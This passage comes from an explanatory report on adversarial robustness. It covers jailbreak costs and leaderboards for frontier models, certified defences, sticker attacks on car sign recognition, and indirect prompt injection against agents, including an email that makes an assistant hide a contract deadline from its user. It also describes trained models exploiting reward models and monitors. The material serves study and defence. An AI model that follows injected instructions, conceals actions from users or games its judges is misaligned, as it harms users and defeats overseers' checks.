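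The third system shows how much a result can depend on who is attacking. No one in the paid red-teaming programme found a method that got the system to answer all the programme's questions in about as much detail as an unprotected model would. Experts outside the programme did, using automated tools and considerable effort.

A successful jailbreak can also make the model less capable. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two attack methods on difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74% to 32% with one and to 49% with the other. They don't rely on this effect for protection, because attackers could probably find methods that weaken the model less.

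### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, measured attackers' effort in its *Frontier AI Trends Report*. It compared two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts needed 10 minutes to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse in the first system, using a publicly known weakness. For the second, they had to develop a new method, which took more than seven hours, about 40 times as long.

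Both systems still failed, as did every other system the institute had tested. The institute doesn't name the two systems, so some of the difference between them may come from differences between companies rather than change over time. The hours experts needed are also a poor guide to how long beginners would take, which is probably much longer.

Protection was also much weaker outside biology. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a researcher at the institute, contrasts the five hours needed to break safeguards against biological misuse with 10 minutes for other harmful content. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break. In data from a public attack competition, capability explained only about 10% of the variation in robustness. The institute concludes that the strength of safeguards depends mostly on how much effort a company puts into them.

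Matt Fredrikson, chief executive of Gray Swan, which runs such tests commercially, also reports progress. In *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026), he says that skilled contestants in 2024 could usually jailbreak even the better-protected models within about a day. He says the models have since become substantially more robust and take more technical skill to test. His company sells red-teaming, so he has an interest in describing the work as difficult.

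Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the chance that a single attempt at chemical misuse succeeds at 5.7% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon and 1.4% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, both released in November 2026. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 12 attempts on the first model and 50 on the second. The attacker therefore needs only a few dozen more prompts to make up for a fourfold lower success rate, unless the company notices the failed attempts and closes the account.

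### Putting a price on a jailbreak

FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, measures robustness in dollars. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested four flagship models in July 2026 on requests about chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear, explosive and cyber threats. They combined 67 mostly public jailbreak techniques into 1,500 complete attacks, 1,000 chosen at random and 500 put together by an experienced red-teamer.

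Timm and colleagues first tested each attack on eight requests per domain, then on 24 more if it succeeded on at least half, and finally on a full set of 72. They call an attack universal if it works on at least 75% of the full set in one domain. Testing in stages saves money because bad attacks are dropped early, as a sensible attacker would drop them.

| Model | Universal jailbreaks, random search | Universal jailbreaks, expert's choice | Average cost to find one by random search |
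|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 of 1,000 | 385 of 500 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 of 1,000 | 231 of 500 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found |

The prices of $58 and $278 are simple averages: the money spent on a model divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. Timm and colleagues also estimate what an attacker would expect to spend to find just one in a particular domain. The formula behind this estimate is

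$$\text{cost}=c\,\big[8+s\,(103-8)\big]\times\frac{n}{\sum_v w_v}\times r$$

Here $c$ is the price of one attempt, and $s$ is the share of candidate attacks that pass a screen of eight requests. Those that pass are tested with 95 more requests, for a total of 103. The fraction is the number of candidates an attacker expects to try, where $n$ is the size of the pool and $w_v$ is the chance that candidate $v$ passes both stages. The factor $r$ raises the cost if the successful attacks are near-copies of one another, since the attacker then has fewer distinct attacks that work.

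Suppose an attempt costs two cents and a tenth of candidates pass the screen. Each candidate then needs 17.5 attempts on average and costs 35 cents. If one candidate in 100 is universal, the attacker expects to spend $35, and a redundancy factor of three would raise this to $105. With their real data, Timm and colleagues get $102 to $206 for Grok and $307 to $581 for Gemini in four of the five domains. These figures aren't comparable with the simple averages, which aren't corrected for near-copies.

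Biology is the exception. Random search found no universal jailbreak for it in any of the four models, including the two that failed in every other domain. The expert's attacks produced ten universal biology jailbreaks for Grok 4.3 but none for Grok 4.5, even though Grok 4.5 was at least as weak in the other domains. This suggests that companies can strengthen one domain without making the model more robust in general.

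### What it means for a model to hold

*Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI's announcement, says the two stronger models "held" and that finding a universal jailbreak this way would probably cost more than $14,000, if one exists. The estimated minimum is the same $14,200 for every combination of model and domain in which random search found nothing, because it reflects how much testing FAR.AI did. The true cost could be just above that or far higher.

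If a share $p$ of all possible combinations were universal jailbreaks, the chance of finding none in 1,000 random draws would be $(1-p)^{1000}$, which is 5% when $p$ is 0.3%. Finding none therefore gives reasonable confidence that fewer than three combinations in a thousand work. But the techniques can form more than 100 million combinations, so as many as 300,000 working jailbreaks would be consistent with that result. The failure of 500 expert-chosen attacks makes that many unlikely but can't rule out a few.

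Timm and colleagues also left out attacks that adapt to the target's replies, which are often more powerful. Their automated judge missed 24% of the successful jailbreaks that people found in a validation sample, so the true number for the weaker models may be higher. But the prices are for an attacker who already has FAR.AI's tools, and the judge didn't check whether the harmful answers were accurate. The prices are therefore more useful for comparing models than for predicting what a criminal would spend.

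### A guarantee from noisy copies

A certified defence proves that no change within a stated limit can alter the model's answer to a particular input, whereas red-teaming can only show that known attackers failed. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023) argue in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?* that certification is a way out of the cycle in which each new defence lasts until someone finds a better attack. But checking a neural network exactly is NP-complete, so no known method is fast for every network, and certifying large models requires shortcuts.

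Randomised smoothing, which Jeremy Cohen and colleagues put into its standard form in 2019, is the best-known shortcut. The system makes many copies of an image, adds different random noise to each, classifies them all and returns the most common answer. Suppose the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation $\sigma$, and the network gives the top answer for a share $p$ of all possible noisy copies. The answer then can't change as long as the attacker's change has a total Euclidean length of less than

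$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the matching number of standard deviations on a bell curve. For example, if $\sigma$ is 0.5 and 98% of copies get the same answer, $R$ is $0.5\times2.05$, or about 1.03, on a scale where each pixel value runs from 0 to 1.

The guarantee works because the attacker can only move the centre of the noise. The noisy copies of the original image and of the attacked image form two clouds, which overlap a great deal if the change is small. A network that gives one answer for nearly all of the first cloud must give the same answer for most of the second. This is true of any network, so smoothing can be applied to a very large model without examining its weights.

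The system can't test every possible noisy copy, so it estimates $p$ from a sample and allows for sampling error. The sample size limits the guarantee even if every copy in the sample gets the same answer. The limits below allow a 0.1% chance of error.

| Noisy copies, all with the same answer | Largest change that can be certified |
|---|---|
| 100 | $1.50\,\sigma$ |
| 1,000 | $2.46\,\sigma$ |
| 10,000 | $3.20\,\sigma$ |
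| 100,000 | $3.81\,\sigma$ |

On CIFAR-10, a change of 8/255 to all 3,072 numbers in an image has a length of $0.0314\times\sqrt{3072}$, or 1.74. With $\sigma$ at 0.5, which is very heavy noise, the guarantee covers changes only up to a length of 1.60, even if the classifier gives all 10,000 noisy copies the same label. Heavier noise would extend the guarantee but hide more of the image.

Researchers commonly use 100,000 copies. Certifying one thumbnail this way would take about $10^{16}$ operations for a network the size of the CIFAR-10 record holder, or 25 seconds on an H100 chip. That is about two cents at the rental price used earlier, but 100,000 times the cost of an ordinary prediction. Mangal and colleagues note that researchers usually test such methods on only 1% of ImageNet's validation images to save time.

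Certified accuracy is the share of test images that a system labels correctly and certifies. In 2023, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues reached 71% on ImageNet by using an image generator to remove the noise before classification. Their guarantee covers changes with a length of up to 0.5. A change of that length, spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, moves each value by about a third of one brightness step, while the usual ImageNet attack can move every value by four steps. AdvXL therefore scored its 71% under AutoAttack against a much larger change, but without a proof.

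Mangal and colleagues prefer networks built with a known limit on how fast their outputs can change as the input changes. Such a network can certify an answer from a single prediction by comparing the answer's lead over the next-best one with that limit. They argue that, in theory, a network can combine accuracy, robustness and certification with little computation if images of different classes are far enough apart. They acknowledge that few companies use certified defences. Certification helps little against jailbreaks, because it needs a precise set of permitted changes and nobody can write down every rewording that keeps a request's meaning.

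### Does this make robustness affordable?

Safeguard classifiers are the strongest evidence against the claim that robustness doesn't scale economically. With perhaps 1% more computing, a company can make an attack that took minutes take hours or days. Adam Gleave, FAR.AI's chief executive and a contributor to the leaderboard, said in 2024 that the contest between attackers and defenders heavily favoured attackers. *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, a Cognitive Revolution podcast interview about the leaderboard, describes him as "until recently fairly bearish" about defences against misuse.

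Safeguard classifiers need few resources because their task is easier than CIFAR-10. They check for only a few subjects, can block uncertain cases, and run on a company's own computers, where an attacker sees only whether a request got through. The results support the view that blocking dangerous answers is easier than classifying everything correctly. They don't show that the classifier, or the model behind it, would withstand an attacker who had the weights.

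Covering more subjects would increase the number of refused queries. If ten separate classifiers each refused a different 0.05% of queries, together they would refuse 0.5%, more than the 0.38% refusal rate that limited the use of the 2025 system. Classifiers for subjects with many legitimate uses, such as computer security, would probably produce more false alarms than those for nuclear weapons do.

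Whether attackers can undo the protection for less than it costs depends on how long a jailbreak lasts. Seven hours of expert work at, say, $200 an hour costs $1,400, far less than a large company spends on screening. But the screening protects against every attacker, and Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026), in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, say companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they learn of it. The attacker then has to pay for another. They add that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report jailbreaks, which gives the jailbreaks longer to do harm. Limiting queries and banning suspicious accounts also raise the attacker's costs, though none of these tests measured the increase.

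None of this works once a company publishes a model's weights, because users can run the model without the classifier and nobody can ban them or recall the copies. Davies estimates that open-weight models are about 15 times easier to break. *Security Stress Test* (2026) reports that low-skill attackers got past the built-in safeguards of DeepSeek-V4-Pro, an open-weight model, 98% to 100% of the time in every domain tested. One public jailbreak for its predecessor still worked unchanged. An attacker who can use any capable model will choose the easiest one to break, so one company's spending on safeguards does little to stop misuse while a comparable model remains unprotected.

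## What does the gap mean for machine learning in safety-relevant settings?

Safety engineers usually reason in failure rates. For a large passenger aircraft, regulators expect a catastrophic failure less than about once in a billion flight hours. Using such a figure means assuming that the conditions that cause the failure arise by chance. But an attacker searches for those conditions and creates them, so a failure rate measured in ordinary use is a poor guide to what an attacker can achieve.

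The record CIFAR-10 network misclassifies about 6% of ordinary test photographs. Its robust accuracy is 74%, so an attacker who can change each pixel value by up to 8/255 can make it misclassify about a quarter of the photographs.

### Why high accuracy does not limit an attacker

If every stop sign had a sticker in one of a million equally common patterns, and a car's camera model missed only the signs with one particular pattern, the model would be 99.9999% accurate in ordinary traffic. A car that passed 20 stop signs an hour would miss one about every 50,000 hours. But an attacker who found the bad pattern could print it and stick it on any sign, and the model would miss that sign every time. Its robust accuracy against an attacker who can choose the sticker would therefore be zero. High accuracy shows that failures are rare among normal inputs, but not that an attacker would have trouble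 producing one.

Engineers often reach very low failure rates by duplicating components. If two models each miss one sign in a million, and their errors are independent, both will miss the same sign only once in a trillion. But if the same sticker fools both, the second model adds no protection against it. This is a risk with neural networks because attacks computed for one often work on another. Similarly, a sticker that fools one car can fool a whole fleet running the same software.

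The attacker may also choose the starting image, whereas robust accuracy is an average over test images that were not selected for being easy to attack. If an attacker has ten photographs and needs the model to misread only one, then at 74% robust accuracy the chance that at least one will work is $1-0.74^{10}$, or about 95%.

### Stickers on real cars

*Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs* (2019), an early test of altered signs on a commercial car, reported a successful attack. The broadest test so far is *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, by Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024). They tested three published attacks, each of which uses printed stickers to hide a sign from the car, on four recent cars from best-selling US brands. Carmakers keep their models secret, so the team computed the sticker patterns on two public object detectors and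 hoped they would also work on the cars. They used stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, but not every car could read both, which left 30 combinations of car, sign, attack and detector. They tried each combination three times.

The attack failed every time in 28 of the 30 combinations and worked every time in the other two, both against the same car's stop-sign detection. The overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers for attacks carried over to another model. Published rates were also a poor guide to which attacks would work. The attack with the highest published rate, 89.8%, never worked, while one with a published rate of 18.9% was used in one of the two successful combinations.

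Wang and colleagues suggest that memory is part of the explanation. They showed each car a sign for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute, and then drove past the spot. Three of the four cars kept the sign in memory. An attack that hides a sign from such a car has to work at every moment when the car could read it, whereas a fake sign has to work only once. Suppose a car gets five chances to read a sign as it approaches, and the attack works on each independently with probability $f$. The chance of hiding a real sign is then $f^5$, and the chance of passing off a fake one is $1-(1-f)^5$.

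| Success at each moment | Hiding a real sign | Passing off a fake sign |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.001% | 41% |
| 50% | 3% | 97% |
| 90% | 59% | Nearly 100% |

Earlier papers had mostly averaged an attack's success over individual moments. When Wang and colleagues took the system's memory into account, some hiding attacks with published success rates of 50% to 90% succeeded at most 6.6% of the time, even when the attacker had full access to the model. The success rate of one fake-sign attack rose from an average of less than 70% to 98.2%.

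But memory can't be the whole explanation for the failures on real cars. The one car without memory resisted every attack, and the one vulnerable car had it. The tests also took place at 5 mph in bright sunshine, with only three runs per combination. An attack that works 63% of the time would fail all three runs about one time in 20. And the team computed the patterns without adjusting them to the cars. An attacker who owned one of these cars could keep adjusting a pattern until it worked, then use it against every car of that model.

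A missed sign is dangerous only if the car or driver then does something dangerous. *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) tested three attacks on object detectors running inside a whole driving system, with tracking, planning and control. *Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) summarises the result as showing that an attack can make a detector miss more than 70% of objects without affecting how the car drives. But the 2023 study also proposed a new attack that takes the whole system into account.

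Later simulations are less reassuring. In *AD²* (2026), attacks that altered only some of the camera frames significantly degraded the driving. In *Beyond Crash* (2026), the attacker drives in front of the victim's car and displays patterns that steer it. The victim's car reached the attacker's chosen destination on 34 of 39 simulated routes, though the only physical test used a small model car.

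Anyone can reach a road sign, but a vandal who wants cars to run a stop sign can cover it with a bag or take it down, which affects human drivers too. A computed sticker is mainly useful to someone who wants to affect only automated cars, or to leave a sign that passers-by won't report. The attack in *Beyond Crash* has no such simple substitute, but it requires a second vehicle, a display and continuous tracking of the target.

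### Medical images and the price of protection

An attacker could alter a medical scan so that a diagnostic model reports cancer in a healthy patient or misses it in a sick one. Raff, Benaroch and Farris (2023) argue in *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* that changing the patient's record would have the same effect and take considerably less work than altering the image undetected.

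This argument is convincing when the attacker is an outsider who has to break into a hospital's systems. It is weaker when the attacker supplies the image legitimately, such as a clinic that earns more when software confirms a serious diagnosis. The clinic doesn't have to break in, and an altered scan might survive an audit that would catch a false record. None of the eight case studies that Raff and colleagues examined involves medicine, so both sides are reasoning about motives rather than incidents.

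Raff and colleagues also offer a way to decide whether a robust model is worth having. Let $A$ be the accuracy of an ordinary model, $z$ the accuracy lost by making it robust, $p$ the share of inputs that are attacks, and $c_n$ and $c_a$ the costs of an ordinary error and a successful attack. They assume that every attack on the ordinary model succeeds, and that the robust model does as well on attacked inputs as on any others. The two models then cost the same when

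$$c_n(1-p)(1-A)+c_a\,p=(1-A+z)\big[c_n(1-p)+c_a\,p\big]$$

If both kinds of error are equally harmful, this reduces to $z=pA$. Suppose a hospital's model reads 100,000 scans with 95% accuracy, and making it robust lowers its accuracy by one percentage point. The robust model makes about 1,000 extra errors on ordinary patients, so it is worthwhile only if attackers alter more than about 1,050 of the scans. If a successful attack does 100 times as much harm as an ordinary error, about 11 altered scans are enough.

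Current robust models fall short of the formula's assumptions. The record CIFAR-10 network loses nearly six points of clean accuracy and resists only 74% of attacks. If all errors were equally harmful, attacks would have to make up about 7% of inputs before the network beat the best undefended classifier. If a successful attack were 100 times as harmful as an ordinary mistake, that threshold would fall to one input in 1,300. These figures leave out the cost of training. Raff and colleagues conclude that most companies shouldn't build robust models, but under their own formula the answer can change completely when successful attacks are much more harmful than ordinary mistakes.

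### Do real attackers compute perturbations?

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023), a team of academics and practitioners, looked for such attacks outside the laboratory. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms, and found no incident that stemmed from adversarial examples. They then examined a security company's phishing detector, which gave uncertain results for some 9,000 phishing pages in July 2022. Most of these pages looked unlike anything in the training data, and a small sample of the rest used decades-old tricks.

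Human expertise also mattered in a 2021 contest to get phishing pages past a detector. The winning team used 320 queries but submitted last, while the third-placed team used 608 and submitted first. Both teams relied entirely on their knowledge of phishing. Counting queries, as most research papers do, therefore leaves out much of an attacker's effort. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) likewise argues that real intruders can't see the gradients of a model that detects network intrusions, and that simple blind changes are more practical.

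This evidence is incomplete, partly because an incident enters a database only if someone notices and reports it. The phishing sample consisted of pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that the detector confidently misclassified. Apruzzese and colleagues raised the question themselves at the end of their talk and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)."

Attackers can also exploit the same weaknesses without gradients. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) considers an attacker who replaces the gradient with random trial and error but otherwise searches in the same way. This takes more attempts but doesn't require access to the model's weights. The absence of gradients in real attacks is therefore some reassurance about gradient-based techniques, but it doesn't show that the models are secure.

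Mangal and colleagues defend work on small perturbations for a different reason, which doesn't depend on how many attackers compute them. Engineers who try to prove that a camera-guided machine is safe need to know how often its vision model can be wrong, and a more accurate model supports a stronger proof. Mangal and colleagues show that certification can give them a figure that holds under attack. If images of different classes are at least twice the perturbation limit apart, no attack within the limit can push a model's accuracy below the share of images that it both labels correctly and certifies.

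They also cite evidence that models trained for robustness tend to be more accurate on the inputs where they are robust, and infer that improving robustness can make the whole system safer even when nobody is attacking it. That inference rests on a correlation. The guarantee also covers only small changes to the image, so it wouldn't cover a sticker, which changes a few pixels drastically. Checking even a small adversarially trained network can take up to five minutes per image, which is too slow for a moving car that needs an answer in a fraction of a second.

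### Agents that read strangers' text

An agent is a language model that acts through tools, such as an email account, a web browser or a programming environment. In an indirect prompt injection, the attacker puts instructions in something the agent will read while it works for someone else. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the attacker only needs to be able to place text in a web page, email, document or database that the agent consults, and does not need access to the user's conversation.

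The largest public test was a competition run by Gray Swan with several AI companies and government institutes. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people attempted about 272,000 attacks on 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, the attacker controlled one piece of text and had to make the agent do something specific and harmful. In nearly all of them, the agent also had to give the user no sign of this in its final reply. In one scenario, a marketing email made an assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of its summary.

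Attacks succeeded against all 13 models, at rates ranging from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. If attempts were independent, an attacker would have an even chance of at least one success after about 140 attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 and eight on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Successes grew roughly in proportion to attempts throughout the contest, so attackers weren't running out of ideas.

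Attacking was in some ways easier in the contest than it would be in practice, because participants could read the conversation up to the point of attack, knew exactly which action to aim for, and could watch the agent's response and try again. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat their results as an upper bound on vulnerability within a single turn, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. But the rates average over beginners and failed first drafts, and a finished attack can work much more often. Some attack strategies worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on several families of models. Even at a 0.5% success rate, an attacker who emailed such an attack to 10,000 agents would take over about 50 of them.

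The models in that contest date from 2025, but tests of newer ones have found the same problem. *INFUSE* (2026) ran 41,824 attacks on 19 models, and a substantial fraction succeeded. It also found that greater capability alone did not make models robust and that agents rarely refused explicitly. In *LivePI* (2026), instructions sent by email succeeded 2% to 20% of the time, depending on the model. Even the most resistant model remained vulnerable to text in group chats and links to code repositories, perhaps because agents normally take instructions from those places. The survey cites success rates of 50% to 80% for coding agents already on the market.

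These percentages are hard to compare because each test uses its own attacks, tasks and definition of success. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), published by the model's developer, warns against comparing results across developers because Gray Swan tested the model with an automated attacker that had trained against Claude models. An attacker trained against one company's models may make another company's models look safer than they are.

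AI companies do not dispute the problem. Dziemian and co-authors, including employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, suggest that the attacks reveal "fundamental weaknesses in instruction following architectures".

The argument that attackers have easier options than fooling the model does not apply to prompt injection, which is itself easy. Stealing a stop sign is easier than hiding it with a computed pattern, but few attacks are easier than writing an instruction in an email. The attacker could try to deceive the user instead, but the same email can do both. *AgentCanary* (2026) adds that a planted instruction can persist and reach many agents, so even a moderate success rate leads to many successful attacks as agents handle more work.

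### Designing around a model that can be fooled

If nobody can make the model robust enough, designers can still reduce what an attacker gains by fooling it. Raff and colleagues suggest restricting access first. A company can require a credit card or a security key to submit inputs, which makes repeated attempts more costly and easier to trace. An email agent could read only messages from known senders. Restricting access does little to protect a car, because anyone can alter a road sign, or an agent that must search the open web.

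A second check helps if the same attack can't fool it too. Another camera model trained on similar photographs may share the first model's weaknesses. A map of stop signs relies on different evidence and, where it is up to date, would reveal both hidden and fake signs. But when Wang and colleagues read the websites and manuals of 13 car brands that offer sign recognition, they found that 12 brands mentioned only cameras.

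Limiting what the model can do is more reliable than trying to recognise every attack, but the limits have to apply to the consequences of its actions. In the competition, the harmful action was always related to the agent's task. An agent that sorts email must be able to mark messages as read, and one that fixes bugs must be able to change code. Those permissions are enough for an attacker to hide a deadline or insert a backdoor, so blocking tools that the task doesn't need wouldn't have stopped these attacks. Making the actions reversible would have limited the damage, for example by keeping unread copies of messages or testing code changes before they take effect.

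A person should confirm any irreversible action, such as sending money or deleting the only copy of a file, before the agent takes it. The confirmation has to show the action directly from the tool call, because an injected instruction can also control a description written by the agent. Dziemian and colleagues note that the full record of an agent's actions is usually too long and complex for people to check effectively, so confirmation works only if the system asks for it rarely.

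Facebook's spam detection, which Apruzzese and colleagues describe, combines several of these measures. The outer layers block attacks at scale, such as repeated probing. The system uses deep learning mainly in the innermost layer, which few events reach. It bases its verdict on several layers and delays acting on it, so a spammer can't easily tell which message triggered which response.

Monitoring also shows whether stronger protection is worthwhile. If experts check 3,800 randomly chosen inputs and find no attacks, the operator can be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about one input in 1,300. That is the rate at which the record CIFAR-10 network would start to be worth using if attacks cost 100 times as much as ordinary errors. This check works only if the experts can recognise an attack, and a new one could begin the next day. Raff and colleagues also recommend retraining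 regularly so that old attacks stop working. They cite tests in which attackers with imperfect knowledge of a model succeeded at most 33% of the time, compared with 100% for those with full knowledge.

Some systems can switch to a safer mode when they detect an attack. *AD²* includes a detector for altered camera frames and proposes handing control to a backup, but its tests assumed the attacker didn't know about the detector. For agents, the most effective single defence *INFUSE* tried was telling the model more firmly to ignore embedded instructions, though this affected some models' usefulness. Safeguard classifiers built for chat did poorly on instructions hidden in an agent's surroundings.

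These measures fail when the model runs on the attacker's computer. Raff and colleagues give the example of Cylance, whose antivirus software used machine learning. Researchers took the software apart, found text it associated with harmless programs, and added that text to malware to get the malware past the software. A company can't restrict access to software it sells to everyone, so Raff and colleagues accept that a robust model is one of the few options in this case.

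In other cases, the right decision is not to deploy the model. If strangers control the input, there is no independent check, and the action is both harmful and too fast for a person to stop, none of the measures above makes up for a model that an attacker can fool at will. A person who has other evidence can still use the model's output as advice.

### What the rules require

*Article 15* of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity". One paragraph covers errors and faults, and suggests redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. The next covers attacks, explicitly including adversarial examples, and calls for measures to "prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for" them where appropriate. A maker might therefore be able to comply by using a fallible model inside a well-designed system.

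Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical level for accuracy or robustness. Makers must declare their systems' accuracy in the instructions, and the Commission must encourage the development of benchmarks and ways to measure robustness. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte et al. identify shortcomings in these provisions and try to connect their legal terms with those machine learning researchers use.

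The requirements don't apply yet. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them, mainly because standards and national authorities weren't ready. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products covered by Annex I. Annex III includes biometrics, critical infrastructure, education, employment and border control, so an agent that only sorts email would probably fall outside it.

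Medical devices remain under the high-risk rules and have until the 2028 date to comply, as the law firm Reed Smith notes. Manufacturers can keep selling models they put on the market before then without meeting the new requirements, as long as the design stays the same. The regulation moved machinery to its own sector's rules, which must offer a consistent level of protection. Civil aviation and road vehicles also have their own rules, and regulators must take the AI Act's requirements into account when they write them.

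The regulation also narrowed the definition of a safety component, one of the ways a system can become high-risk. To count, a system must now be intended to prevent or reduce risks to health, safety or property, and its provider determines what it is intended for. Features meant only for convenience or user assistance don't count. How well this works will depend on whether people rely on such features for safety anyway.

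Guidance elsewhere doesn't set a minimum accuracy under attack either. In 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published AI 100-2, a voluntary taxonomy that gives developers common names for attacks and defences. The US Food and Drug Administration's draft guidance of January 2025 on AI in medical devices lists model evasion among the threats that makers should address. In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency asks applicants to verify that their models are robust, but it sets no numerical target for accuracy under attack, even though aviation has long had such targets for failures that happen by chance.

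## What does it mean when one AI system judges another?

Hiding a stop sign or hijacking an email agent takes an attacker who wants the model to fail, but training one AI system on another's judgement creates similar pressure without one. If a developer rewards a language model for answers that a second model scores highly, training favours all of those answers, including the ones the second model overrates.

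The best-known case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which developers use to turn a raw language model into a helpful assistant. People can't read everything the model writes during training, so they compare a sample of answers in pairs and pick the better one. A reward model then learns to predict their choices. It gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ a score $R(x,y)$, and the predicted chance that people prefer $y_0$ to $y_1$ is

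$$\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(R(x,y_1)-R(x,y_0)\big)}$$

An answer that scores two points higher than another should therefore win 88% of comparisons. The developer then trains the language model, called the policy in this setting, to write answers that score highly. If training goes on too long, the scores keep rising while the answers get worse, which researchers call over-optimisation.

A learned monitor is a model that checks another model's behaviour for signs of trouble. It comes under the same pressure if the developer trains the other model to pass its checks. Some pressure remains even if the monitor only decides which finished models to keep. Suppose every training run produces an unsafe model, and the monitor has a 90% chance of catching each one. A developer who keeps retraining until a model passes will accept an unsafe one after ten runs on average.

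### Why an exploitable judge could undermine training

Adam Gleave and others at FAR.AI have argued that this problem threatens many plans for making advanced AI safe. Most of these plans use helper models to train or check a main model, because people can't supervise everything it does. The helpers have weaknesses like those of other machine learning models. When a helper's score is the training signal, training rewards the main model for exploiting those weaknesses, so it may learn to produce whatever the helper overrates. The main model needs no intelligence or intent to do this, since methods as simple as PGD can find the mistakes of very complex networks. People can correct this behavior while they can still tell good work from bad, but developers need helpers most for work that people can't judge.

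The danger is greatest when the developer uses the helper to supply the reward. A model that only imitates human demonstrations has no judge to exploit, though it will probably not perform much better than the people it copies. A tool that inspects a finished model's weights is also harder to fool, because the model has little direct control over its own weights.

Other alignment researchers doubt that oversight needs adversarially robust judges. They point out that developers can retrain the judge and limit how far the model being trained moves from familiar answers, and that ordinary training is a weaker search for the judge's mistakes than a deliberate attack.

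### Retraining the judge as the policy changes

A reward model doesn't have to be right about every possible answer if people keep supplying new comparisons. When the policy finds an answer the reward model overrates, people mark it down and retrain the reward model. On this view, poor robustness only means RLHF needs more human feedback, and larger models have tended to learn more from each example.

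But the amount of extra feedback needed could be enormous. A few rounds may be enough if each correction fixes a whole family of mistakes. If people have to correct nearly every mistake separately, though, the reward model saves little work, and they might as well score the policy's answers themselves. Deliberate adversarial training has left models vulnerable, so there is little reason to expect the accidental adversarial training in RLHF to do better.

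*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) tested retraining over four rounds. A reward model with 7 billion parameters stood in for the human judges, and much smaller ones, mostly with 70 million parameters, learned to predict its choices. In the first round, long training drove the policy's true score below zero. By the fourth, the true score stayed positive even when the policy had moved far from its starting point. But gains levelled off after about three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained under every method.

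The best method kept all the old comparisons and restarted the policy from its original version each round. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from earlier over-optimisation. Developers may therefore need to discard what the policy learned from the old judge as well as retrain the judge. The experiment used a policy with only 410 million parameters and a simulated judge that was always available and applied the same standards throughout, so it can't show how many rounds a large model with human judges would need.

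### Keeping the policy near familiar answers

Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy moves away from its starting version:

$$R(x,y)-\beta\,\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

Here $\pi$ and $\pi_0$ are the probabilities that the current policy and the starting version give to an answer, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm's average over the policy's answers is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two distributions differ. The penalty discourages strange answers, on which a reward model is least reliable.

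But the penalty can fail if the reward model occasionally makes gigantic errors, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) explains. Suppose the starting model writes a particular gibberish answer once in a billion answers, and the reward model scores it at a million. A policy that writes it once in a thousand answers, and otherwise behaves as before, raises its average score by 1,000 without improving its answers. Its KL divergence from the starting model is only about 0.013, so the penalty is tiny. Capping the reward prevents this, and training may never find such a policy anyway.

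A strong penalty also limits useful learning. This matters little if the starting model already has the skills the developer wants and RLHF only has to bring them out, but it matters more if the developer wants the model to do something better than any person can, which may take long training that moves the model far from its starting point.

### Does ordinary training find the worst mistakes?

RLHF rewards a policy for high scores from a reward model, even when the scores are wrong. Good answers often score well, so the policy may improve for a long time before it starts to exploit the reward model's errors, whereas an attacker looks only for such errors.

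In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) compared the two. They trained one policy in the ordinary way, but for three times the number of steps that gave the best results. They trained another by rewarding answers that the target reward model scored above average but a second reward model scored very low. The table shows how often human judges found that the target had preferred the worse of two answers.

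| Target reward model (parameters) | Ordinary training, continued too long | Policy trained to fool the target |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork (27 billion) | 20% | 100% |
| Llama-Nemotron (70 billion) | 24% | 83% |
| Nemotron-4 (340 billion) | 18% | 79% |

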